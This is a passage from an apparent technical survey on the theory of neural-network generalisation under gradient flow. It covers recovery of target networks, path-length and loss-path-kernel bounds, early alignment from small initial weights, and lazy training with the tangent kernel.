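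If the network can represent the target exactly and the labels are noiseless, the fraction can reach zero. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that a random point of the zero-loss set is perfect with probability one once the number of samples exceeds the codimension of the largest branch. In the running example this takes five samples. The imperfect minima then form at most curves, while the idle-neuron branch is a plane, so a random draw almost never lands on an imperfect minimum.

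Yoshida and colleagues extended this to parameter settings that only nearly fit the data. A random point within distance ε of the zero-loss set has test error at most (qε)², except with probability of order ε. Here q is an upper bound on how fast the network's output changes with its parameters.

Gradient flow, however, can end on a curve of solutions that a random draw from the zero-loss set would never hit. If the loss is Morse–Bott along a curve of imperfect minima, every flow that starts close enough to a point in the curve's interior ends on the curve, so the curve attracts a region of positive volume. A statement about typical solutions therefore applies to a trained network only to the extent that training reaches typical solutions.

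### A bound from the distance travelled

The bound L(δ + ℓ) is useful only if a perfect minimum is known to be nearby. Other bounds cover the whole training run from its initial weights and don't require this. *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives one such bound. It assumes that the Łojasiewicz inequality, with the loss measured from its minimum, holds with the same constant c and exponent μ along the entire path.

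The path-length argument then confines the final weights to a ball around the initial ones. Weights in this ball represent fewer functions than the whole parameter space does, and the Rademacher complexity of those functions, a standard measure of how well they could fit random labels, gives a bound on the test error. If c is small or μ is close to 1, the path can be longer, so the ball is larger and the bound is weaker.

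For a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons that reaches zero training loss, the main term of the bound is of order 1/(c²(1 − μ)²√n), where n is the number of samples. A second term is at least 3√(3m/n) times the largest possible loss, so the bound is informative only if n exceeds 27m. The 1,100-parameter network with 100 neurons would need more than 2,700 samples, so the bound is uninformative when that network is overparameterised. For very wide networks, Liu and colleagues use a separate bound based on a fixed kernel.

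Liu and colleagues obtain the constants c and μ from a finished training run. They record the loss and the size of its gradient during training, fit a straight line to their logarithms to find μ, and then choose c so that the inequality holds at every recorded point. The theorem for two-layer networks also assumes that similar constants hold for most other samples of the same size, and they support this assumption with repeated runs.

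In their test on two classes of CIFAR10, the computed bound fell as the sample grew. When they randomly flipped some labels, c fell and μ rose, which correctly predicts worse generalisation. But they computed the bound only up to a constant factor, so the experiment confirms the trend without showing how tight the bound is.

### Bounds from the loss path kernel

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, use more information about the path than its length. Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss on one example z, and let the training loss be the average over the n training examples. Under gradient flow, the loss on any example z, including one outside the training set, changes at the rate

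dℓ(θ, z)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, z)·∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

Training example zᵢ therefore lowers the loss on z whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. The *loss path kernel* K(z, zᵢ) is the integral of their inner product over the training time T, and it measures how similar the two examples' gradients were during training. For a network of any width, the final loss on z is exactly its initial loss minus the average of K(z, zᵢ) over the training set.

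It is not yet a bound, because the kernel depends on the training set. Chen and colleagues therefore consider all the kernels that other training sets of the same size could produce. If these kernels differ little from one another, the trained network cannot depend much on the particular sample it was trained on, and the gap between test and training loss must be small.

To estimate this variation, they trained the network again on between 20 and 100 further samples. The task was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 1,000 training images and a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons. Their complexity estimate was 0.03, for a loss of at most 1. They report 1.44, 140.7 and 55,957.3 for three older approaches, all too large to be informative.

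The 0.03 is an incomplete guarantee because the theorem also adds a confidence term of 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ here is the permitted probability of failure. For 1,000 samples this term is about 0.13 at 95% confidence, and it exceeds 0.05 at any confidence level. The complexity estimate also uses the largest value over the kernels computed, whereas the theorem requires the largest over all possible kernels. Chen and colleagues used extreme-value statistics to argue that the difference is small.

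The procedure needs a lot of additional data, and anyone who has that data could measure the test error directly. A test set of 1,000 fresh examples bounds the average loss from above to within 0.04 at 95% confidence.

A later version removes the need for further samples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, showed that replacing one training example changes the path only slightly, so the kernels from different samples stay close together. The main term of the new bound depends only on the run itself:

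Γ = (2/n)·√(R(0) − R(T))·√(Σᵢ ∫ |∇ℓ(θ(t), zᵢ)|² dt)

Here R(0) and R(T) are the training losses at the start and end, and the integral is over the training time. Γ is small when the gradients shrink quickly during the run.

The full bound also contains the confidence term and a remainder that grows with the training time T. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the remainder is of order n^(−3/4) if T is fixed, is of order n^(−1/4) if T grows like √n, and doesn't shrink if T grows like n. Slow convergence therefore weakens the guarantee. If the loss falls exponentially, training to a loss of 1/√n leaves a remainder of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If the loss falls only like 1/t², as on the merged branch, reaching that loss takes time of order n^(1/4), and the remainder is of order n^(−3/8).

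Chen and colleagues tested Γ on a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons, trained on 4,000 CIFAR10 images of cats and dogs. Γ rose and then levelled off with the true gap between test and training loss, and it increased when they replaced some labels with random ones. An older bound based on the size of the weights gave 12,557.3 for the same network. Γ also followed the gap for ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR10. These comparisons leave out the remainder, so they show Γ is a good indicator of overfitting but do not guarantee a particular test error.

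None of these methods can certify a finite-width run before training, because they use constants and gradients from the run itself. A version of the 2023 bound can be computed in advance, but only in the infinite-width limit, where the network's kernel stays fixed. Chen and colleagues did, however, make predictions early in training, using a simplified form of their bound to choose among 100 randomly selected architectures after two passes through the data. The chosen networks averaged 93.79% test accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 94.37% for the best architecture in the whole collection.

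All three bounds also require initial weights chosen without reference to the training sample. If training starts at the member of the cosh family with s = 2, the loss on the square sample is already zero, so the weights never move. The distance travelled and Γ are then both zero, although the function is 626% too high at (1, 1). The theorems do not cover this case, because choosing that starting point requires knowing the sample. For the same reason, they do not apply to a run that continues from weights already trained on the same data, unless the calculation includes the earlier training.

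## Starting from small weights

The recovery results so far require the flow to come near a suitable perfect minimum, and random starting weights are usually far from one. When the random weights are very small, however, theory can predict much of what the flow does. All such runs begin close to the origin, where every weight is zero, and leave it in nearly the same way.

### Growth along one direction

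Suppose the activation satisfies σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) = 1, as tanh does. At the origin the gradient is then zero, so a flow that starts exactly there never moves. If the weights are tiny but not zero, the network's output is still almost zero. The error on sample i is therefore about −yᵢ, where yᵢ is the label, and σ(wₖ·xᵢ) is about wₖ·xᵢ. The equations of motion reduce to

daₖ/dt = 2wₖ·γ

dwₖ/dt = 2aₖγ, where γ = Σ yᵢxᵢ

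The data enter only through the vector γ, and the neurons do not influence one another. Each neuron's weights split into three parts:

- Cₖ = aₖ|γ| + wₖ·γ grows like e^(2|γ|t).
- aₖ|γ| − wₖ·γ shrinks like e^(−2|γ|t).
- The part of wₖ perpendicular to γ stays constant.

If the initial weights are small enough, the growing part dominates long before the approximation breaks down. By then aₖ is about Cₖe^(2|γ|t)/(2|γ|), and wₖ is about aₖγ/|γ|. All input weights point along γ or directly against it, so the neurons differ only in size and sign. This clustering is called *early alignment* or *condensation*.

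Zhao and colleagues used this calculation to explain their experiments on one-neuron targets. In one experiment, the target is tanh(x + 1) and the six inputs are evenly spaced between −2 and 2. If we count the constant inside each neuron as the weight on a second input fixed at 1, γ is about (5.06, 2.43). The neurons therefore first line up in the direction (0.90, 0.43), about 19 degrees from the target's direction (1, 1).

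The size of a neuron's starting weights predicts its Cₖ poorly. For example, two neurons with (output weight, input weight, constant) equal to 10⁻⁸ × (1, 0.5, −2) and 10⁻⁸ × (−0.5, 1, 2) have weight vectors of the same length. But C₁ is 0.46 times C₂, because more of the first neuron's weight lies in directions that do not grow.

### The initial imbalance ratio

Multiplying all the Cₖ by the same positive number has the same effect as starting the growth earlier or later, so the flow leaves the origin at a different time but follows the same path. In the limit of small weights, the path depends only on the ratios of the Cₖ, which Zhao and colleagues call the *initial imbalance ratio*. For two neurons, it is the single number C₁/C₂.

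Their proof compares flows that start from the same weights multiplied by different small factors α, following each flow until it reaches a small sphere around the origin. The sphere must be small enough that the linear approximation still holds when the flow arrives, but large enough that the other parts of the weights are negligible by then. With a radius of about √α, both errors are of order √α relative to the radius. The paths therefore converge to a limiting path as α goes to zero, once time is shifted to account for flows with smaller α taking longer to reach the sphere.

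The same holds for the endpoint under further conditions. If the activation is analytic and the limiting path stays bounded, the path converges to a single point by Łojasiewicz's inequality. If this point is not a saddle (a stationary point from which the loss can still fall in some direction), flows from small enough weights end close to it, and the endpoint depends continuously on the ratios. Zhao and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the limiting path avoids saddles.

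They tested the prediction by training two tanh neurons five times on the six evenly spaced points, with different random seeds and starting scales. Each time, they rescaled the second neuron so that C₁/C₂ was 0.5. Once shifted in time, the loss curves and parameter paths coincided. The same happened with 500 input coordinates and 500 samples.

For a network of m neurons, the possible endpoints therefore depend on only m − 1 numbers, regardless of the number of input coordinates. With two neurons, they lie along a curve. The stability theorem covers almost every point of a branch, but a curve can run through the points it excludes, so training from small weights can end at one of those points more often than a random draw from the branch would.

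The theorem does not apply to the exponential neurons of the running example, because σ(0) = 1 and the origin is not a stationary point. Both output weights immediately start growing at the same rate, 2Σyᵢ, so the neurons start out nearly identical whatever their small initial weights. In the limit as the initial weights go to zero, the neurons follow the path of an identical pair that starts from zero.

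If ā is positive and the samples are not all on one line, that path can converge only to the middle of the merged branch. At a stationary point of an identical pair with output weight a and input weights w, the sum Σ rᵢe^(w·xᵢ)(c + b·xᵢ) must be zero for every number c and vector b. The output weight must be positive there, since otherwise all the errors would be negative. Each error rᵢ then has the same sign as ln(2a/ā) + (w − w̄)·xᵢ. Setting c + b·xᵢ equal to this expression makes every term non-negative, so all the errors are zero and both neurons are copies of the target neuron. Even with three samples, starting from smaller weights can therefore make the final error as small as desired, although a typical start does not reach exactly zero error.

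### Which branch the runs reached

Tanh neurons have an additional symmetry. Reversing the signs of a neuron's input and output weights leaves its function unchanged but reverses the sign of Cₖ, so only the absolute value of C₁/C₂ matters. A pair with ratio −1 behaves like a pair with ratio 1, and the merged branch includes pairs in which one neuron is a sign-reversed copy of the other.

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two tanh neurons on the six evenly spaced points from 400 random seeds, with starting weights of scale 10⁻⁸. Every run recovered the target. When |C₁/C₂| was between about 0.74 and 1.35, the run ended on the merged branch, where both neurons contribute. Outside this range, it ended on the idle-neuron branch, and the neuron with the smaller |Cₖ| became idle. The two limits are reciprocals because swapping the neurons inverts the ratio. The endpoints lay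 on a curve and moved closer to the merged branch as the ratio approached 1.

If the starting weights are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, so are C₁ and C₂. The ratio then falls between 0.74 and 1.35 with probability about 0.19, so roughly one run in five should end on the merged branch, where convergence is slow. The pair with ratio 0.46 would end on the idle-neuron branch. The limits 0.74 and 1.35 hold for this target and sample, and there is no general formula for them.

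Leaving the origin takes a negligible part of the training. At the learning rate of 0.05 used in these runs, the linear equations predict that growth by a factor of 10⁸ takes about 75 of the million steps in each run.

Parallel neurons can end up on different branches because tanh is nonlinear. As the weights grow, the larger neuron leaves the straight part of the tanh curve first, so the two neurons receive different gradients and their directions separate. If they start at the same size (ratio 1), they never separate. If the second neuron starts at zero (ratio 0), it stays there and the first learns the target alone.

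### Recovery with two to six samples

Besides the runs with four to six samples mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues did runs with two and three samples, also using normally distributed inputs and starting weights of scale 10⁻²⁰. The table shows how the outcome depended on the ratio, defined here as the smaller |Cₖ| divided by the larger.

| Samples | Ratios from which training recovered the target |
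|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | Only 0 and 1 |
| 4 | A range of ratios for some samples, none for others |
| 5 | All ratios for some samples, only part of the range for others |
| 6 | All ratios |

Two samples are too few to determine even a single neuron, which has three parameters. Infinitely many one-neuron functions fit the two labels, and nothing in the data distinguishes the target from the others.

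With three samples, no perfect minimum is recovery stable, yet two ratios work because of symmetry. At ratio 1 the identical pair behaves like one neuron, and at ratio 0 only one neuron changes. Either way there are three parameters to determine, and three samples are enough. Random weights give exactly 0 or 1 with probability zero. But because the endpoint depends continuously on the ratio, a run that starts near one of these values ends with a small error. (The same symmetry suggests that the exact ratios 0 and 1 should also work for the four-point samples on which no run succeeded.)

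With four samples, the idle-neuron branch is separated, and a range of ratios can lead to it. With five samples, both branches are separated, but some runs still ended at imperfect minima elsewhere.

All runs with six samples succeeded, although the general theory excludes isolated wrong solutions only from seven samples.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three input coordinates and a constant, which gives ten parameters. The optimistic sample size is 5, and the idle-neuron and merged branches separate at 6 and 9 samples. With five samples, training could recover the target at ratios 0 and 1. With six to eight samples, recovery became more common, but runs with ratios near 0 failed. With nine or ten samples, training recovered the target at all ratios.

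The failures near 0 come from an exceptional point on the idle-neuron branch, where the idle neuron's input and output weights are all zero. A very small ratio leads close to this point, and Zhao and colleagues found imperfect minima near it. A calculation that they do not give explains why these minima disappear at nine samples. Let d be the number of input coordinates, including the constant. Near the point, the idle neuron adds approximately a₂w₂·x to the output, a linear function with d adjustable coefficients. The active neuron can change its function in d + 1 independent ways. With up to 2d well-placed samples, some combination of these changes cancels on every sample, which gives imperfect minima arbitrarily close to the point, but with 2d + 1 samples no combination does. In this experiment d is 4, so nine samples are needed to remove the minima. With one input and a constant, d is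 2 and five samples are needed, so ratios near 0 are also risky with four.

### Larger scales and wider networks

In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and kept the inputs evenly spaced between −2 and 2, using 100 seeds for each scale. The error on new inputs tended to rise with the scale, most visibly with three and four samples. With random inputs, they averaged 50 runs for each combination of scale and sample size. More samples reduced the average error, and reduced it more when the starting weights were smaller.

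To check the theory in a wider network, they trained 1,000 neurons with the activation x/(1 + x²) on six training points. Four runs had different seeds and starting scales but the same ratios between the Cₖ. Their loss curves and parameter paths again coincided once shifted in time.

In another test, tanh networks of several widths learned the target from three evenly spaced points, with initial weights of scale 10⁻²⁰. Only the neurons with the largest |Cₖ| developed substantial weights, so a wide network behaved like a much narrower one. The wide networks also had low errors on new inputs. This is good evidence that small initial weights favour simple functions, but not that they lead to exact recovery from three samples. The target was also a single neuron, so a bias towards few active neurons was an advantage.

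### After the weights leave the origin

If the target has several neurons, the network's response to all of them grows together in the first growth phase, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) shows this for networks with a single output and smooth activations that satisfy σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) > 0.

They also calculate how long the network stays near the origin. If both layers of a two-layer network start at scale ε, the escape time is proportional to log(1/ε)/Γ, where Γ = |γ|/n for a finite sample with the loss averaged over it. Making ε a thousand times smaller only adds a fixed delay. If three or more layers start small, the escape time instead grows like a power of 1/ε. The result requires Γ > 0, so it doesn't cover targets whose labels have no linear correlation with the inputs.

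The next stage is often another plateau. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, trained a network of 50 neurons with activation t² on 100 samples from a two-neuron target. The loss alternated between long flat stretches and sudden drops. Most weights were still close to zero when the network left the origin, and they stayed close to zero until it reached the next saddle.

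Kumar and Haupt prove a version of this for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. While the weights are small, their direction converges to one determined by the data. If that direction satisfies a strict maximum condition, flows that converge to it then leave the origin along nearly the same path. The proof requires a smoother activation than ReLU and covers the flow only up to the first saddle after the origin.

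Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, follow the whole path in a small case. Two ReLU neurons learn a target made of two others, whose input weights have length 1 and form an angle of at most 90 degrees. All output weights are fixed at 1, and the loss is half the average squared error over all normally distributed inputs. Starting from small weights, the flow has three stages:

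1. Both neurons turn towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the two target neurons.
2. They grow until together they form the best single neuron along the bisector. This is a saddle.
3. Small differences between them grow exponentially, and each neuron moves to a different target neuron.

The third stage is slow to begin because the bisector gives a linear signal, while the difference between the target neurons gives a weaker, quadratic one. For target neurons at right angles, the formulas of Li and colleagues give both trained neurons a length of 0.76 at the saddle, where their difference grows like e^(0.60t). For a suitable set of small random starts, which occurs with constant probability, making the starting weights ten times smaller delays the split by about 1.6 units of time, and multiplying the number of input coordinates by 100 delays it by about 2.3.

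Li and colleagues also prove that the flow reaches the target from almost every starting point, whatever its scale. Every stationary point where both neurons have non-zero weights is either a perfect minimum or a saddle, and almost no flow ends at a saddle. This is one of the few complete results for a target with more than one neuron. But the proof assumes unlimited data, and with a finite sample the split may never happen.

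### When small weights stop short of zero loss

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove that training from small weights can fail to fit three points, however wide the network is. They use ReLU neurons, which respond only to samples with w·x > 0, so the direction in which a neuron turns depends on which samples activate it. A dataset can have several such directions, but their three points have only one.

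A data set that meets their conditions has inputs −0.95, 0 and 0.95, each with a second coordinate fixed at 1, and labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons fit it exactly:

max(0, x + 0.05) + max(0, −x + 0.05)

When the weights start small, every neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on at least one sample turns towards γ = (0, 2.1). It is then active on all three samples, and its output hardly depends on x. Together these neurons converge to the best linear fit, which here is the constant 0.7, and the flow stops there with a sum of squared errors of 0.54.

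The network cannot correct this constant fit, which is too high at the middle point and too low at the ends. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight would not help, because a ReLU function is convex and so the neuron would subtract at least as much, on average, at the ends as in the middle. A neuron with a positive output weight and a different direction would help, but all such neurons have turned so that they output zero on the data.

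The theorem requires each output weight to start at least as large in magnitude as the length of the neuron's input weight vector, which prevents the output weight from changing sign. If some output weights start smaller, they can change sign during alignment, and training does reach zero loss on these three points. But Boursier and Flammarion found a larger data set on which training failed even without this condition, leaving a network equivalent to five neurons when eight were needed.

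Not fitting the data can also improve the result. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider labels that come from a linear function plus random noise. Under restrictive assumptions on the inputs and starting weights, they prove that on the order of d³ log d samples are enough to stop the network from fitting the noise. It instead converges to a function close to the ordinary least squares fit. This holds at any width, even with far more parameters than samples.

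The experiments used 10,000 neurons, five input coordinates, and more general inputs and starting weights. Up to about 3,000 samples, the network fitted the noisy labels exactly and had a much higher test error than least squares. With more samples, it no longer fitted them exactly, and its test error fell close to the noise level. With 500 samples, 69% of the neurons pointed clearly away from the least-squares direction (absolute cosine similarity below 0.9), while 91% were closely aligned with it when there were 5,000 samples. With ten input coordinates, the network stopped fitting the labels exactly at around 10,000 samples but came close to least squares only at around 80,000.

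A large step size can also keep training from reaching a zero-loss solution, so Boursier and Flammarion tested whether that had happened. They took a network trained on 8,000 samples, with a training loss of about 0.082, and continued training it while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The loss levelled off slightly above 0.0815, which suggests that the network had reached a stationary point of the loss and that large steps were not keeping it from a better one.

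It is less clear how far the objection applies to smooth activations. The proofs depend on whole ranges of directions ending up with no neurons, which can happen with ReLU because it has a corner at zero. In theory, an infinitely wide network with a differentiable activation keeps neurons in all directions and fits the data if training converges. But when Boursier and Flammarion replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth activation of similar shape, a network with 10,000 neurons failed to fit 500 noisy samples. They did not report the learning-rate test for GeLU, so those runs could have been stuck or just very slow.

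A network can still fit the data well after early alignment. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, study classification data in which inputs from the same class are positively correlated and inputs from different classes are negatively correlated. The neurons align with one class or the other, and the loss then falls to zero at a rate of order 1/t. The few directions left after alignment are enough to separate these classes, whereas the single direction left in the three-point example cannot fit the labels.

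The theory of perfect and imperfect minima describes only flows that come close to zero loss, so we have to check the training loss before using it. A plateau above zero may be a saddle that the flow will eventually leave, or a local minimum where it will stay. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate starting scale may be the best compromise, since larger initial weights make it easier to reach zero loss but can make the learned function worse on new inputs.

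## Starting from large weights

Large starting weights mostly remove the risk of stopping short of zero loss. In a wide enough network, some setting of the weights with zero loss then lies close to the starting point, and gradient flow reaches it before the network's derivatives have changed much. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this *lazy training* in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The network behaves like a linear model throughout training, so a formula gives the function it learns. That function fits the training data but usually differs from the target.

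### Why a solution lies nearby

In a two-layer network with input weights of ordinary size and output weights of size A, moving the input weights by a distance s changes the output by roughly As, so correcting an error of size |r| takes a movement of about |r|/A. The second derivatives of the output are also proportional to A, so over that distance the first derivatives change by about |r|. This is small compared with their size, A, and the linear approximation improves as A grows.

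Chizat and colleagues express this as a general criterion. Training is lazy if

|r(0)|·‖D²g‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1, where r(0) is the vector of initial errors, ‖J‖ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian and ‖D²g‖ measures the second derivatives. In the example above it is about |r(0)|/A.

The network's initial output has to stay small so that the initial errors don't grow with the weights. One way to ensure this is to start the neurons in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so that their contributions to the output cancel exactly. For a ReLU network with q layers, no biases and zero initial output, multiplying all the initial weights by λ divides the criterion by λ^q.

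Width has a similar effect. If the output is a sum over m independent random neurons multiplied by a factor c, Chizat and colleagues show that the criterion is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mc). The network therefore becomes lazy as it gets wider if c = 1/√m, but not necessarily if c = 1/m. "Large" refers to the neurons' combined scale, mc, so each neuron's contribution can shrink as the network grows.

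### The linearised flow

Near the starting point θ₀, the network is approximately

g(θ, x) ≈ g(θ₀, x) + ∇g(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient of the loss is 2Jᵀr, so the errors obey

dr/dt = J·dθ/dt = −2JJᵀr = −2Kr

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the *tangent kernel* on the sample. Its entry for samples i and j is the inner product of the output's gradients at xᵢ and xⱼ. The part of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−2λt). If the smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive, which requires J to have rank n, then |r(t)| ≤ e^(−2λ_min·t)|r(0)| and the network fits every label.

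The flow only ever moves along combinations of the rows of J. Adding up the whole movement gives the endpoint

θ∞ = θ₀ − JᵀK⁻¹r(0)

Any other zero-loss setting of the linearised network differs from θ∞ by a vector b with Jb = 0. This b is perpendicular to every row of J, and therefore to θ∞ − θ₀, which is a combination of those rows. By Pythagoras' theorem, θ∞ is the zero-loss setting closest to θ₀.

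Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that the linearised network ends at the same point for a wide class of regression losses. To check this, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on four points from sin(4x), once using the squared error as the loss and once using its fourth power. The two learned functions agreed closely at both the training and test points.

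The actual network behaves similarly if the singular values of its Jacobian J stay bounded and away from zero. If the smallest is at least s along the path, the Łojasiewicz inequality holds with μ = ½ and C = 2s, and the earlier bound on the path length becomes |r(0)|/s. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, prove the same bound for gradient descent with small enough steps. If all the singular values lie between s and S within that distance of the start, the endpoint is at most S/s times as far from the start as the nearest zero-loss setting. This condition is harder to meet with more samples, because |r(0)| grows like √n and s tends to fall.

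Satpathi and Srikant (2021), in *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks*, give a sharper result for two-layer ReLU networks. Gradient flow ends within a distance of order m^(−1/4) of the linearised network's nearest solution if the width m is at least of order n⁶.

### The nearest solution need not be the target

The linear model θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃x², with three parameters and two samples, shows what this rule selects. The target is x + x², and the samples are x = −1 and x = 1, with labels 0 and 2. The rows of J are (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so K has diagonal entries 3 and off-diagonal entries 1. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 2, and the errors decay at least as fast as e^(−4t) from any starting weights.

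Zero loss requires θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₃ = 1. The first and third entries of each row are equal, so the flow changes θ₁ and θ₃ by the same amount and never changes their difference. Two starting points therefore give two different functions:

| Start | End | Learned function | Output at x = 3 (target 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½) | ½ + x + ½x² | 8 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (3/2, 1, −½) | 3/2 + x − ½x² | 0 |

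The flow reaches the perfect setting (0, 1, 1) only if θ₃ − θ₁ is exactly 1 at the start, which has probability zero for a random start. When it starts from the origin, the flow stops at a wrong solution 1.22 away, which is closer than the perfect setting at 1.41. The same happens in any linear model with fewer samples than independent features.

Part of the error comes from the function that the network computes before training. Zhang and colleagues show that the learned function is the one learned from zero initial output, plus a leftover. The leftover is the initial function minus the fit that the same procedure, started from zero output, produces from the initial function's values at the sample inputs. In the second row of the table, the initial function is the constant 2 and its fit is 1 + x², so the leftover is 1 − x², which is the difference between the two learned functions. If the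 initial function is random with mean zero, the leftover adds to the expected squared test error unless the sample determines the initial function completely.

To remove it, they subtract a second copy of the network with identical starting weights and divide the result by √2. The initial output is then zero and the tangent kernel is unchanged. On Boston house price data, with 400 training examples and 100,000 hidden neurons, this sped up training and gave a much lower test error. But zero initial output does not guarantee recovery, as the first row of the table shows.

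### The same linearisation at a perfect minimum

The local linear recovery guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, under which a small sample can determine the target, also relies on linearisation, but at a different point. The six-parameter example shows the difference when the target is 2e^(x₁) and the three samples are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 2, 2e and 2.

Suppose the two exponential neurons start with output weights A and −A and all input weights zero. The initial output is zero, and to first order the network can produce only functions of the form c + b·x. As A grows, the learned function approaches the only function of this form that fits the three labels, 2 + 2(e − 1)x₁. At (2, 0), this limit is about 8.9, while the target is about 14.8.

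Linearising at an interior point of the merged branch instead gives functions of the form e^(x₁)(c + b·x). Again, only one of these functions fits the same three samples. It has c = 2 and b = 0, and is the target. The tangent kernel has rank 3 in both cases, but only the second family contains the target.

In a wide network, the number of independent features also differs between a random start and a perfect minimum. It is generally (d + 1)m at the start, but can be as low as the optimistic sample size, (d + 1)m₀, at the minimum. A sample whose size is between these numbers can therefore determine the target at the perfect minimum but leave infinitely many candidates at the start. The start still has the advantage that we can choose it, while training has to find the perfect minimum.

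### A bound from the labels and the kernel

The learned function can still be accurate. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bound its test error using only the training data. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1, and train only the input weights. The output weights stay at 1/√m or −1/√m. For very wide networks, the tangent kernel on the sample approaches a fixed matrix H with entries

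Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ(π − φᵢⱼ)/(2π)

where φᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the network's output, the expected loss on new data is, with high probability, at most

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + (a term of order √(log(n/λ₀)/n))

Here y is the vector of labels and λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H.

The bound follows from how far the weights move during training. When the network's initial output is almost zero, r(0) is about −y, so the endpoint formula gives a distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y). The class of networks whose weights lie within a distance B of their initial values has Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n). The main term of the bound is twice this, with B set to the distance the weights move. The width does not appear in the bound, although the network must be wide enough for the theorem to apply.

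In terms of the eigenvectors vᵢ of H and their eigenvalues λᵢ,

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ

The weights therefore move less to fit labels that lie along eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues. For example, if two inputs have inner product 0.9, H has eigenvalue 0.885 along (1, 1) and 0.115 along (1, −1). If both labels are 1, yᵀH⁻¹y is 2.3. If the labels are 1 and −1, it is about 17, because the weights must move much further to separate two similar inputs.

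On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. As they randomised more of the labels, the main term of the bound rose along with the test error. The eigenvalues also set the training speed, which explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

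For some targets, the main term can be bounded in advance. If the labels are a linear function β·x, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3|β|. With |β| = 1, the main term is therefore at most 0.1 at 1,800 samples, whatever the input dimension d. Ordinary linear regression would recover the same target exactly from d linearly independent samples. The bound guarantees only a small error, not exact recovery, but it covers a much broader class of functions, including even powers of β·x and sums of such terms.

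Anyone can compute yᵀH⁻¹y before training, unlike the path-based bounds for finite networks described earlier. But the accompanying theorem on training speed requires the width m to be at least of order n⁷/λ₀⁴, and for 1,000 samples n⁷ alone is 10²¹. The smallest eigenvalue also tends to zero as the sample grows, so a fixed positive λ₀ is a strong assumption, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*.

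### Later bounds with less width or more movement

One way to avoid depending on the smallest eigenvalue is to ignore the directions where the Jacobian's singular values are small. *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) splits the space of label vectors at a chosen singular-value cutoff. Training quickly fits the part of the labels above the cutoff, and stopping early leaves most of the rest unfitted. If nearly all of the label vector lies above the cutoff, the network generalises even at a constant width. The result also applies to any starting point, including weights from earlier training.

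In the lazy regime, the path-based bound Γ of Chen and colleagues depends on the ratio of the tangent kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The bound stays finite no matter how long training lasts, but for fixed eigenvalues it shrinks with n only if the training time grows more slowly than n.

For classification, newer results replace λ₀ with a margin γ, which measures how clearly the network, linearised at the start, can separate the classes. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) studies networks with smooth activations and L hidden layers. Its proof lets the weights move a distance of order m^(1/(6L+4)) from the start, which grows with the width m, whereas earlier proofs kept them within a fixed distance. After about n steps of gradient descent, the test loss is of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithmic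 factors and a constant that grows exponentially with depth. Many earlier bounds fell only as 1/√n.

Li and colleagues obtain L⁶/(γ²n) for deep ReLU networks, again up to logarithmic factors, so the dependence on the depth L is now polynomial. In both results, the required width grows only logarithmically with n but steeply as the margin γ shrinks. For one hidden layer and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the required width is about 10¹⁰ neurons in Taheri and colleagues' result and about 10⁸ in Li and colleagues'.

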